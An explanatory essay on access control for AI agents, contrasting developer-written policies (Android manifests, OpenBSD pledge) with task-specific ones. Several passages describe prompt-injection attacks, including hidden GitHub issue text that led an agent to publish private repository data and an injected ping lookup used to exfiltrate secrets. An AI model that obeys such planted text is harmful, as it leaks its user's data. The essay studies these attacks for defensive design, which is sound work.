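# Who should specify the resources an AI system may access: developers or operators

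## What does it mean to specify an AI system's access, and who could do it?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that completes a task by calling tools repeatedly. A tool is an ordinary program that the model can invoke, such as a mailbox search or a command line. Tools let an agent read and change things outside itself, so someone has to specify which things it can access. In conventional software, the developer does much of this work. On Android, for example, an app's developer picks from permissions that the makers of the operating system have defined. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) say that developers usually write a program's security policy. They argue that this does not work for agents, because there is no fixed program to analyse and the user's request may be the only statement of purpose.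 That leaves open who should write an agent's policy instead, and how much of it the developer can still write.

### How an agent reaches a resource

Suppose a user asks an agent to find recent emails about an office move, summarise them and save the summary to a file. The agent software, the program wrapped around the model, has already given the model a list of available tools, with a description of each and the syntax for calling it. The model generates a structured message to one of them, such as the mail search, with a search phrase as its argument. The agent software runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and invokes the model again. The model may then request the full text of two emails, and after that call a tool that saves the summary to a file. The loop continues until the model generates a message that ends its turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's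 published description of how its models should behave, sets out this cycle. It also allows the application to choose which tool the model calls, instead of leaving that choice to the model.

The model only produces text. A tool acts on that text with a credential, which is a password, token or logged-in session that a service accepts as proof of identity. The mail search works because somebody connected the user's mail account beforehand. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that four separate entities can be involved in a single action: the model that chose it, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. A valid credential establishes who is asking (authentication) but not whether the user delegated this particular action (authorization), so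 a mail server that checks only the token cannot detect an action the user didn't delegate.

Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling them. When agent software connects to an MCP server, a program that offers such tools, the server supplies their names, descriptions and argument formats, and the model can then call them like any others. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent can therefore gain access to more tools long after its developers have finished with it, whenever somebody connects another server.

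### Permissions and least privilege

A resource is anything an AI system can read, change or use, such as a file, network address, database, account, credential or tool. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, so reading a code repository and writing to it are separate permissions. An access policy is the written rule that sets which permissions a system has. A sandbox is an enforced limit on which resources a running program can reach, whatever the program attempts.

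Engineers judge access policies against the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an account used only for backups has to read files and run the backup program, but it doesn't need to install software, so an administrator withholds that right. The main benefit is that an accident or error can damage only what the program can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder add that privileged programs interact less, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and that investigators have fewer programs to audit if somebody does misuse one.

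All this assumes that somebody knows what the job is. The backup account's job stays the same from year to year. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it with a browser agent whose user asks it to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for hosting code and tracking work on it. A least-privilege policy for that request lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and blocks it from everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. The policy is short and exact, but nobody could have written it before the user typed the request.

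### Declaring, granting and enforcing

"Specifying access" can mean declaring, granting or enforcing it. Declaring is stating what a program needs. A developer typically does this in a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the program requires but doesn't grant them. Granting is allowing the use of a resource, by someone entitled to decide about it. Enforcing is the mechanical task of blocking whatever falls outside the grant. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured enforcement as a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door who checks every access and refuses by default. They preferred that default because a mistake in a rule that gives permission usually causes a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people lets them in and may go unnoticed for a long time.

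Different parties can declare, grant and enforce access. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) announce a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet for November. The agent prepares a purchase and the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, which amounts to a declaration. The user then grants access by authorising the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet handles enforcement by supplying a substitute payment credential for the checkout, so the agent never holds the real card details and cannot leak them. This enforcement does not depend on the model behaving well.

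Enforcement fails if a program can rewrite its own limits. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a hardware register that holds the bounds of the memory a program may use. They observe that there would be no protection if any running program could load that register with any value, so the machine lets only a supervisor program do so. The same problem arises when a coding agent can edit the file containing its own access policy.

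A prompt that tells the model to leave the production database alone does not enforce that limit, though people often rely on it as if it did. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which depends on the input and its context. If a monitor refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% it lets through. By contrast, an agent whose credential carries no right to the production database cannot alter it through that credential, whatever the prompt.

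An analysis of access should also cover who can change a grant. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to know whether a man named O'Hara can reach file X, one must ask whether he has access now, then whether he can change the rule for file X, then whether he can change who may change it. For AI agents, the equivalent rules are changed on the settings page. An organisation that lets its staff add MCP servers to a company agent has given them some of the power to grant access, regardless of its written policy.

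### What there is to specify

The tool list is the coarsest control. If the agent software leaves a tool off the list and refuses calls to it, the model cannot use it. A policy can also attach conditions to a listed tool, such as allowing outgoing email only after a person approves the message, or only while the agent has read nothing from outside the company.

Finer rules restrict the arguments of a call. The same email tool can accept company addresses and reject all others, and a refund tool can reject amounts above fifty dollars. A policy can also limit what a tool returns. When a customer-support agent looks up an order, the database tool can return the delivery status it needs but withhold the customer's payment details. Limiting reads matters because the model cannot pass on information it never receives. Surapani and colleagues accordingly treat low-risk reads, as well as high-consequence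 writes, as needing authorisation.

Rules about a tool call's arguments work only if the arguments indicate what the call will do. Some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen may open a message or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues consider policies at that level nonsensical. Their sandbox for browser agents, ceLLMate, instead checks the HTTP messages passing between browser and website. A deletion has to reach the site as a request no matter how the agent moves the mouse, and the site's developers supply information about what its requests do.

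An agent can also start other agents and hand them parts of the task, so a policy has to specify what these sub-agents inherit. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-formed system each hand-off can only narrow the authority it passes on. They also warn that sub-agents may bring independent credentials and separate memories, which can let authority drift. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a Claude that orchestrates sub-agents acts as their operator or user. A model can therefore grant access itself, which is a good reason to have something other than the model check that access only narrows.

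### The parties

At least seven parties can make some part of these decisions.

| Party | What it controls | An access decision it can make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model's training | How the model treats instructions that arrive in tool output |
| Agent-software developer | The program that runs the loop | Which tools load by default, and whether they run in a sandbox |
| Tool developer | A tool or an MCP server | Which operations exist and what arguments they accept |
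| Operator | Deployment, configuration and credentials | Which tools to switch on, and under which account |
| User | The task | Whether to connect a mailbox or approve a purchase |
| Owner of the accessed service | The mail system, code host or database | What each account or token may do there |
| Platform | An operating system, a cloud service or an organisation's whole computing estate | What no program on it may do, whoever asks |

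Rules of the last kind form a system-wide policy, which no single developer, deployment or user can loosen. Surapani and colleagues list the user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool endpoint as those whose authority counts when a tool runs. They do not list developers as such. Developers shape what is possible beforehand and are usually absent when the tool is called.

One person or company can fill several of these roles. Someone who runs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both operator and user. OpenAI's Agents API, which reached public beta in September according to OpenAI's *release notes* (2026), gives customers agent software that OpenAI manages. Customers connect their own tools and MCP servers, and can run the agent in a sandbox hosted by OpenAI or in one of their own. OpenAI develops both the model and the agent software, and when it hosts the sandbox,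 it also runs the boundary around the agent. The customer still decides which tools to connect.

OpenAI and Anthropic use different terms for roughly the same party. OpenAI defines a "developer" as a customer of its API, the interface through which outside software uses its models. Anthropic defines an "operator" as a company or individual that reaches Claude through the API, typically to build a product. An airline that builds a booking assistant is therefore a developer in OpenAI's terms and an operator in Anthropic's. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 without changing this. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that developers still direct their applications within limits that OpenAI sets, and users steer the model within the bounds set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and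 found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

Both companies' terms blur the difference between developers and operators, which matters for access. A developer, in the ordinary sense, builds part of the system, whether the model, the agent software or a tool. An operator deploys the system and controls its configuration and credentials. The airline might do both, or it might buy the assistant ready-made and only operate it, in which case its developers have never seen the airline's databases.

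### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents sometimes do things their users did not ask for, which makes unneeded permissions matter more. The main cause is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in material it reads as an instruction. For example, one of the emails about the office move might ask for the latest invoices to be sent to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the email as text in one conversation, and it may act on both. OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than commands. These are training goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet its specification.

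Blocking all outside instructions would not work, since agents need some of them. A model cannot use a tool unless the tool's documentation influences it, and MCP descriptions also reach the agent from outside. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such an adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents have trouble establishing where text came from.

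The underlying weakness is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there collected usage statistics, and the staff gave it a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could store them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because of the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

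Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. It was supposed to write the statistics under its own licence and the debugging output under the user's rights. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Its programmers could not have written a check for the directory's name, because the name did not yet exist. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its use, so that a user who wants output in a file must supply the right to write there.

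Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gets the agent to use the user's authority. The stranger who wrote the email has no access to the invoices, but the agent can read them and send mail. The office-move task didn't require sending mail. If the agent had lacked that permission, the planted sentence might still have misled the model, but the agent could not have emailed the invoices.

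It is harder to establish how often excess permissions play a part in real attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on agentic products and found a breach of least privilege in four, including the theft of data through Microsoft Copilot and the leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportion does not show how common such breaches are. Nearly all eleven attacks involved a failure to control where information flowed, including some in which the researchers did not identify overly broad permissions as a problem.

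## Why did application sandboxing rely on developers?

Operating systems had to limit what programs could access long before AI agents existed. Android, Google's phone operating system, and OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, both left much of that decision to the program's developer. Android developers declare the permissions in a manifest, and other parties then decide whether to grant them. On OpenBSD, the developer writes the limits into the program itself.

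### The case for the developer

Christodorescu and colleagues describe the typical Android app as single-purpose. Its developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks, and so can write its policy in advance and show it to the user at installation. For example, the developer of a torch app knows before anyone downloads it that it needs the camera's flash but not the address book. In *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS*, awesomekling makes the same assumption about programs in general. Most of them open some files, read input, write output and perhaps download something, and their developers can declare all of this up front.

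Others can also check the permissions a developer declares. An app's code stays the same from one run to the next, so a reviewer can trace where the app uses a permission and judge whether its advertised function requires that permission.

Application sandboxing relied on developers because only they reliably know why a given app opens a given file. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), which describes Android's design from inside Google, includes the principle that the system must not hand technically detailed security decisions to users who lack the skill to make them. Google cannot study every app either, because Android accepts software from any source without central vetting of developers, and many apps have a very specific purpose and run on only a few devices.

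### How Android divides the decision

A hypothetical app that shows nearby bus stops would need the phone's location and an internet connection. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) documented how Android 2.2 would have handled such an app, and the basic division of labour has lasted.

The platform first defines the permissions that developers can request. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions at three levels. "Normal" permissions cover actions that could annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. "Dangerous" ones cover spending money or gathering private information. The highest level covers powers such as deleting other apps, and in practice only pre-installed software can hold those. A developer can't request anything finer than the platform offers, so the bus-stop app requests general access to the phone's precise location, even though it needs the location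 only when somebody is looking for a bus.

The developer then picks from this set and lists the choices in the app's manifest. Here the list has two entries, one for location and one for the internet.

The user then decides whether to grant the permissions. Under Android 2.2, the user saw the list at installation and could accept all of it or cancel. Since Android 6.0, apps have requested sensitive permissions while running, so the user can decide on each one, though users do not always answer these requests carefully.

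Finally, the system enforces the result. Each app runs in its own process under a low-privilege account and can by default reach only its own files. When the bus-stop app requests the location, the request goes to a separate system process, which checks that the app holds the permission before answering. Android cannot rely on a check inside the app's own copy of the programming library, because the app could bypass the library and contact the system process directly. For internet access, Android adds the app to a group that may open network connections, and the Linux kernel checks that the app belongs to it. If the app tries to read the user's contacts, the check fails, because the manifest doesn't list contacts and Android therefore gives the user no chance to allow it.

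Mayrhofer and colleagues generalise this arrangement into a rule they call multi-party consent. An action should go ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer all agree to it. When a user shares a photo from one app to another, the user agrees by choosing the second app from a menu. The first app's developer has already agreed by writing code that offers the photo, and the second app's developer by writing code that accepts it. The platform agrees by passing the photo across, and it ensures the second app gets nothing else from the first.

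Under this rule, developers request access to the phone in the manifest and also control who gets access to their own app's data. On a traditional desktop, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so ransomware can encrypt that person's files without breaking any rule. Android does not treat an app as fully authorised to act for the user. Even if a malicious app fools a user, the user cannot give it a banking app's private files, because the banking app's developer has not agreed.

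The vetoes are not equally strong. Mayrhofer and colleagues concede that the platform as a whole controls all the data on the phone and enforces everyone's decisions, including its own. They would address this by dividing the platform into components that restrict one another, a goal they say Android has only partly reached. On a phone that an employer manages, the employer's policy can count as one more party, which gives an operator a veto that the app's developer never had to plan for.

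### How OpenBSD programs limit themselves

OpenBSD's designers first tried writing the policy outside the program, using a tool called systrace that let someone list the system calls (requests to the kernel) a program could make. The OpenBSD developer Florian Obser describes the attempt in *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD*. Few application developers knew which system calls their programs made, because library functions made the calls for them. Most programs also need wide access while they start up, before they read anything an attacker could have tampered with, and much less afterwards. A systrace policy could not tighten after start-up, so a program kept its start-up rights until it exited. Only one program in the base system used systrace for long, and an attempt to apply it to a second lasted half a year.

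The replacement, pledge, puts the policy inside the program. According to OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page, the kernel's features fall into about three dozen groups, and a program calls pledge to name the groups it will still need. After that, the kernel kills the program if it tries to use a feature from most of the other groups. Later calls can remove groups from the list but cannot restore them.

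The `ping` program, which tests whether another computer answers, is a useful example. Its start-up, simplified from the code that Obser reproduces, goes like this:

```
1  open a raw network socket          (only the administrator may)
2  give up administrator rights
3  read the user's command-line options
4  if ping should look up host names:   pledge "stdio inet dns"
   otherwise:                           pledge "stdio inet"
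5  send packets and read the replies  (untrusted data)
```

Here "stdio" covers basic operations, "inet" covers networking and "dns" covers looking up names. After line 4, `ping` can no longer open the user's files or start other programs.

Moving line 4 above line 2 would make the kernel kill `ping` during start-up, because neither list allows a process to change the account it runs under. Moving it below line 5 would mean that a malicious reply could exploit a bug in `ping` while the program could still read the user's private keys and send them elsewhere. The right list also depends on an option the user has just typed. Someone who has only the finished program would have to work all of this out from its behaviour. Some programs open each resource only when they need it, so somebody has to reorder the code before a tight pledge is possible. The manual page for OpenBSD's *pledge* in the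 7.8 release warned that using it takes "at least some study and understanding of the interfaces called".

A pledge limits the kinds of operation a program can perform, but not which files it can use. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* gives the example of the Chrome browser, which could still try to read his private keys even with a pledge. OpenBSD therefore added unveil, which lets a program name the paths it needs. The first call hides the rest of the file system, later calls can reveal more, and a final call locks the list. Obser shows how this works in the program that requests network addresses for an OpenBSD machine. One of its processes has to keep administrator rights and cannot use pledge, but it unveils only its configuration file, one network device and its store of address records, so an attacker who took over that process still couldn't read anyone's keys.

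According to its manual page, OpenBSD's *unveil* is only for programs whose developers have applied it carefully. The page calls removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept", because programs misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear.

A program can have several purposes and still use pledge. Beck describes `nc`, a tool for making many sorts of network connection, which starts with a broad pledge and then narrows it to fit the operation the user requested. Comparing the tool to a Swiss army knife, he calls this "a different pledge for each blade". This works because the developer knows every operation the program can perform. Beck also hoped for a command that would apply pledges to any program from outside, perhaps even to compiling the whole system, but he thought this was some way off.

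Pledge is weak when a program starts other programs. Unless the developer has also set promises for them, the new program starts with no pledge, and the manual expresses only the hope that it "makes a new pledge soon". On a FreeBSD mailing list in 2022, David Chisnall gave this gap as his reason for having little interest in pledge as an enforcement mechanism. The objection is weaker for `ping`, which doesn't need to start other programs, than for a command line, which exists to start them.

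The method spread quickly within OpenBSD. Obser reports that nearly all of the base system used pledge in less than a year, after decades in which systrace had one lasting user. isopenbsdsecu.re, an independent review of OpenBSD's security features, also finds pledge in almost every program that comes with the system. But OpenBSD is an easy case for developer-written policy. The same project maintains the kernel and the base programs, so the people adding a pledge can read all the code involved, and they gain nothing by requesting more access than a program needs. Most Android app developers, by contrast, work outside the platform project, vary in skill and have their own commercial interests.

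### How often Android developers asked for too much

Felt and colleagues tested whether those outsiders followed least privilege by comparing the permissions in each app's manifest with the permissions its code could use. They first had to find out which parts of Android required which permissions, because the documentation covered few of these requirements. They modified Android 2.2 to record every permission check, then ran automated tests that called as many of its functions as possible. They found 1,259 functions that checked for a permission. The documentation gave the requirements for 78 of them, and for six of those it disagreed with what Android did.

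They then built a tool, Stowaway, that read an app's compiled code, worked out the largest set of permissions the app might need and flagged any others its manifest requested. They ran it on 940 apps downloaded in October 2010, most of them among the most popular in Google's store. They also checked every warning by hand for 40 of these apps.

| Apps | Number | Flagged as asking for too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
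| Also checked by hand | 40 | 18, of which 17 were correct |
| Automated check, all calls resolved | 795 | 32.7% |
| Automated check, some calls unresolved | 105 | 53.3% |

Roughly a third of the apps in the study asked for permissions that their code did not use. Felt and colleagues report that the automated check flagged 323 of 900 apps, or about 36%, although their own breakdown adds up to 316. The best estimate comes from the 795 apps that Stowaway could analyse fully. It flagged 32.7% of these, which Felt and colleagues reduce to 30.4% to allow for false alarms, using the error rate for individual warnings (3 in 42). The error rate for whole apps (1 in 18) would give about 31%. The true figure may be higher, because Stowaway counted a permission as needed even if only dead code used it. Android and its documentation have changed a great deal since the study, so the figure is now historical.

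The excess was usually small. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues conclude that developers were trying to follow least privilege and sometimes failing. That seems fair, although these counts don't show how serious each permission is. An unneeded permission to make phone calls, which 6% of the over-privileged apps had, is worse than one to see whether the phone has a connection, which 16% had.

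Many of the errors came from confusion about which app needed a permission. Of the apps that needlessly requested camera permission, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app. Only that app needed the permission, but developers assumed that theirs did too. The same mistake accounted for 82% of needless internet requests, where an app only opened a page in the browser. Other developers requested permissions with similar names in pairs, or copied wrong advice from message boards. Some left in permissions they had used only for testing. Five of the 900 apps requested a nonexistent permission because Android's documentation listed it.

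Felt and colleagues measured whether the code used a permission, not whether the app should have it. A torch app that copied the user's contacts to a server would pass Stowaway's test if its manifest listed the contacts and internet permissions. The tool could detect carelessness, but someone would also have to compare the code with the app's stated purpose to detect dishonesty.

### Why a developer might over-ask, and who can refuse

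The imbalance that Saltzer and Schroeder noticed in access rules also affects manifests. A missing permission breaks a feature the first time somebody tests it, but an extra one breaks nothing, so developers who are unsure whether they need a permission tend to request it. Android developers were often unsure because the documentation was so thin.

Some developers may also have requested unnecessary permissions on purpose. Felt and colleagues point out that Android did not automatically update an app if the new version requested more permissions. The rule was meant to protect users from apps that quietly expanded their access, but it gave developers a reason to request permissions early. A developer who expected to add a camera feature next year could request camera access now, so that the update would install without the user having to approve it. However, a long list of permissions might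 put some users off, which would discourage extra requests. The researchers could not determine how many of the extra requests were deliberate.

A malicious developer doesn't need to exceed the manifest. Someone writing spyware can list contacts, location and the internet, and if the user accepts, Android will enforce a policy that permits the spying. The manifest limits such a developer only if somebody else reads it and refuses. Standard versions of Android silently ignore requests from ordinary apps for the highest level of permissions, which 9% of the over-privileged apps requested without needing them. Users can refuse the rest. Third parties can also help. Kirin, an earlier tool, checked an app's requested permissions against a set of security rules at installation. Google also scans apps submitted to its store, but Mayrhofer and colleagues count this as a complement to the platform's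 security model, not part of it.

Developer-written limits work better against somebody who takes over an honest program. Obser says that OpenBSD's techniques are aimed at attackers who are already running their own code inside a program. If a flaw in the bus-stop app lets an attacker in, the attacker gets the location and an internet connection but cannot read the contacts, because the developer never asked for them. Here the developer's knowledge of what the app needs serves the user's interests, and the policy is useful even without outside review.

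### What developer-written policy assumes

Android and OpenBSD both depend on assumptions that hold for most ordinary programs, and they may not hold for an AI agent:

1. The code is fixed. The developer writes the policy for the same program that later runs, and a reviewer can compare the two. Some Android apps already strained this in 2011. They chose which functions to call by name while running, and Stowaway could not resolve all such calls in 105 of 900 apps.

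2. The purpose is narrow enough to list in advance. A tool such as `nc` can do several jobs, but its developer has thought of each one and can write a pledge for it.

3. Each permission keeps a stable meaning. When OpenBSD's developers consider adding a system call to an existing promise, they first evaluate what every program already using that promise would gain. Otherwise, old programs would acquire new rights without anyone having decided to give them any. Android's permissions were less tidy: 8% of the over-privileged apps still requested location permissions that Android had deprecated in 2008.

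4. An accountable author stands behind the policy. Android developers sign their apps, so nobody else can alter an installed app's code or release an update in the developer's name. The signature doesn't establish that the developer is honest, and Android trusts the signing key implicitly when the user first installs the app.

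## Where does a developer's knowledge of legitimate behaviour run out?

Two of those assumptions fail for a general-purpose agent, because its developers cannot read the program it will run and don't know what people will ask it to do. The other two become weaker. A permission that is harmless in one task can be dangerous in the next, and an agent's actions don't come from a single author.

### No fixed program

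A reviewer can trace why an Android app requests the phone's location. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for an agent, because a language model "represents all possible programs at once". The agent software is ordinary code, but a reviewer who reads it finds only a loop that invokes a model and runs whatever tool call the model returns. The sequence of calls and their arguments doesn't exist until somebody sets a task.

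Written instructions don't fix an agent's sequence of tool calls either. Many agents load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. The model picks the tools as it goes, so one skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that people often mistake a skill for a precise workflow. They studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Such agents can install skills written by strangers, and some can modify their own code, so a review before release covers only part of what the agent will later be able to do.

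### No purpose until the user asks

OpenBSD's `ping` reads an option from its user, then applies one of two lists of permissions that its developer wrote beforehand. A user's request to an AI agent likewise determines which permissions the agent needs, but the request is free text, so the developer cannot write a list for every possible request.

In the earlier GitLab example, after the agent has commented on issue 745, the user types "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent now has to read the whole issue and post nothing. A fixed policy that allows both tasks lets the agent post comments while it reads text that other people wrote, which is when an injected instruction is most likely to reach it.

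Changing the policy between the two requests is safer. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest erasing the agent's context and working out a new policy from the second request alone, but the agent then forgets what it learned during the first task. If it keeps its context, something has to derive the new policy while untrusted text from GitLab is already in the conversation, which they leave as an open research problem. In either case, the new policy is chosen between two messages from the user, long after the developer's work is over.

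Sometimes even the user's request doesn't settle what the agent needs. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google system for controlling agents, gives the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". The right recipient and amount are in the transaction history, so nobody can write an exact rule for the payment until the agent has read that history. Other requests are vague. "Handle my inbox" could justify deleting messages or answering them, and the user may not have decided which.

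### Permissions that change with the task

On Android, permission to use the camera means much the same in every app, but what an agent's permission means depends more on the task. Tiffany and colleagues point out that using a tool to send money is appropriate when the user asks for a refund, but is theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Anyone writing a policy in advance has to either allow the tool and risk theft, or forbid it and block the refund.

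In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a sensitive action as over-privileged for a given request if the request did not authorise it or the agent could have met the user's goal without it. One of their examples is a skill that analyses code repositories, collects details of the user's computer and sends the finished report to an outside server. Collecting the details and sending the report are legitimate if the user asked for an analysis with those details and a synchronised report, but excessive if the user only wanted a local summary of risky changes.

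They applied the definition to 68,312 published skills and found that 6,590, or nearly 10%, over-reached on at least one request. Their tool generated the requests from each skill's structure, so the figure counts skills that can over-reach on a plausible task, not how often real users run into the problem. Some of these skills were probably malicious and others careless, and the definition deliberately covers both.

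Developers of agent software have misjudged permissions in this way too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let `ping` run freely. People use `ping` to test connections, but it also looks up whatever host name it receives, and an injected instruction made the agent use that lookup to send secrets off the developer's machine. Christodorescu and colleagues rightly treat the exemption as a mistake, but they also object to letting the agent use every shell command, with any arguments, throughout a task. They describe a similar problem with a tool in the coding agent Devin that makes a local port public for testing. They write that a list of safe ports would help, but that the right list might depend on the prompt.

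It is even harder to write rules for a tool that runs arbitrary Python code. The argument to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, so a rule can check both. The argument to the Python tool is a program, and someone would have to analyse it to find out what it does.

### Who is the author?

A company that signs and ships an agent is accountable for its code, and is plainly at fault if the agent's loop skips an approval check. But the agent's actions result from the model, the user's request, tool descriptions by several developers and any text the agent has read, so signing the software cannot guarantee the plans the model will form later. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) makes the related point that the security models of conventional operating systems assume a known identity with stable intentions.

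### How the excess grows

The cost of fixing permissions in advance can be stated exactly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, observe that a grant wide enough for every task will often include more than any one of them needs. Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs, and let P be the set that somebody grants before any task arrives. If the agent has to be able to complete every task it supports, then:

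```
P must contain    N(t1) ∪ N(t2) ∪ ... ∪ N(tn)
excess during t = P − N(t)
```

Supporting another task can enlarge the combined set of resources that a program's tasks need, but never shrink it. If the new task needs nothing new, the program has no more excess access than before, so a torch app with ten brightness settings is no harder to confine than one with a single setting. The excess grows when tasks need different resources, and people want general-purpose agents because their tasks differ.

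Take an agent that supports three tasks on GitHub, simplified here:

| Task | Permissions it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Summarise the open issues in public repository A | List A's issues; read A's issues |
| Fix a failing build in A | Read A's code; write A's code |
| Explain the code in private repository B | Read B's code |

A fixed grant for all three tasks has five permissions, three of which are unnecessary during the summary. The grant also lets the system read private code from B and write it into A, where anyone can see it, though none of the tasks needs that combination. Each permission is justified on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

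Real grants are much larger. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub's own MCP server. Its user logs in with a classic personal access token, an older type of credential, that carries the broad "repo" scope. This gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for any repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools, so the other 38 or so, including all 16 that can write, are unnecessary for that task.

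Suppose, for illustration, that the user can access 50 repositories. If each tool in each repository counts as one permission, the token covers 40 × 50 = 2,000 permissions, including 800 that allow writing, but the summary needs only two. With 100 repositories, the token would cover 4,000 permissions, and the summary would still need two. This count is crude because some tools don't act on a repository, and permission to overwrite code matters more than permission to read a label.

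Some of this excess comes from coarse tokens rather than from generality. A classic token reaches repositories that the user may never want the agent to touch, so P is larger than the union of what all the tasks need. A fine-grained token that can only read one repository would remove that excess for the summary task. But the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user must either create a new token for each task or use one that covers them all. Better tokens can therefore reduce P to the union, but not to N(t) as long as the grant is fixed.

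GitHub (2026) announced in January that its MCP server detects the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools they don't cover, which would have failed anyway. For a given token, the tool list is the same whether the user wants a summary or a repair, because the server has no information about the task.

A small experiment illustrates the choice between a grant that is too broad and one that is too narrow. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gave an agent 20 file and email tasks and ran them five times under different policies:

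| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding any change | 0.0 | Yes |

The test for inappropriate actions used an email that asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to another address. Forwarding them was right when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but wrong when the user had asked it to sort the inbox. The permissive policy allowed forwarding in both cases.

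This experiment demonstrates the problem more than it measures it. Every task required some change to a file or mailbox, so a policy against all changes had to score zero, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old. A careful developer could also write a better fixed policy than either of these. But no fixed policy could correctly decide whether to allow forwarding for both requests, because the action was identical and only the request differed. Tsai and Bagdasarian therefore tried generating a policy from each task, which has its own problems.

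### How injected text used the excess

Excess permissions do no harm until they are used, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how injected text could make an agent use them. The researchers set up a user with a public repository and some private ones. They then posted an issue on the public repository, as any stranger could, containing hidden instructions for an agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in the public one. As in the three-task example, the agent could both read private material and write in public, and the user's request needed neither permission.

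Invariant Labs sells a product that defends against such attacks, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious. The researchers staged the attack with their own repositories. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, though many users switch that off. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* still agrees that the server had no bug and that the agent could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's account.

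Every tool worked as described, so the server's developers had no faulty code to repair. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone, and that general model training could not account for what each deployment would need to protect. The model in the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus, was among the newest at the time, but it still followed the instructions.

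### Agents whose developers still know the job

The argument is much weaker for a narrow agent. A bot that refunds orders for an online shop, for example, handles tasks that differ only in the customer, the order and the amount. Its developer can write one rule for all of them, which lets the bot look up only the current customer's orders and refund no more than that customer paid. N(t) hardly changes from one task to the next, and the excess stays small. Tiffany and colleagues, who argue against fixed policies for general-purpose agents, accept that such policies suit single-purpose ones.

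The bot's narrowness has to come from its tools. If its developer gives it a command line and a prompt telling it to handle only refunds, it is still a general-purpose agent. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. Even a well-designed bot may later have to change delivery addresses and answer questions about accounts, and each new duty enlarges its fixed grant of access.

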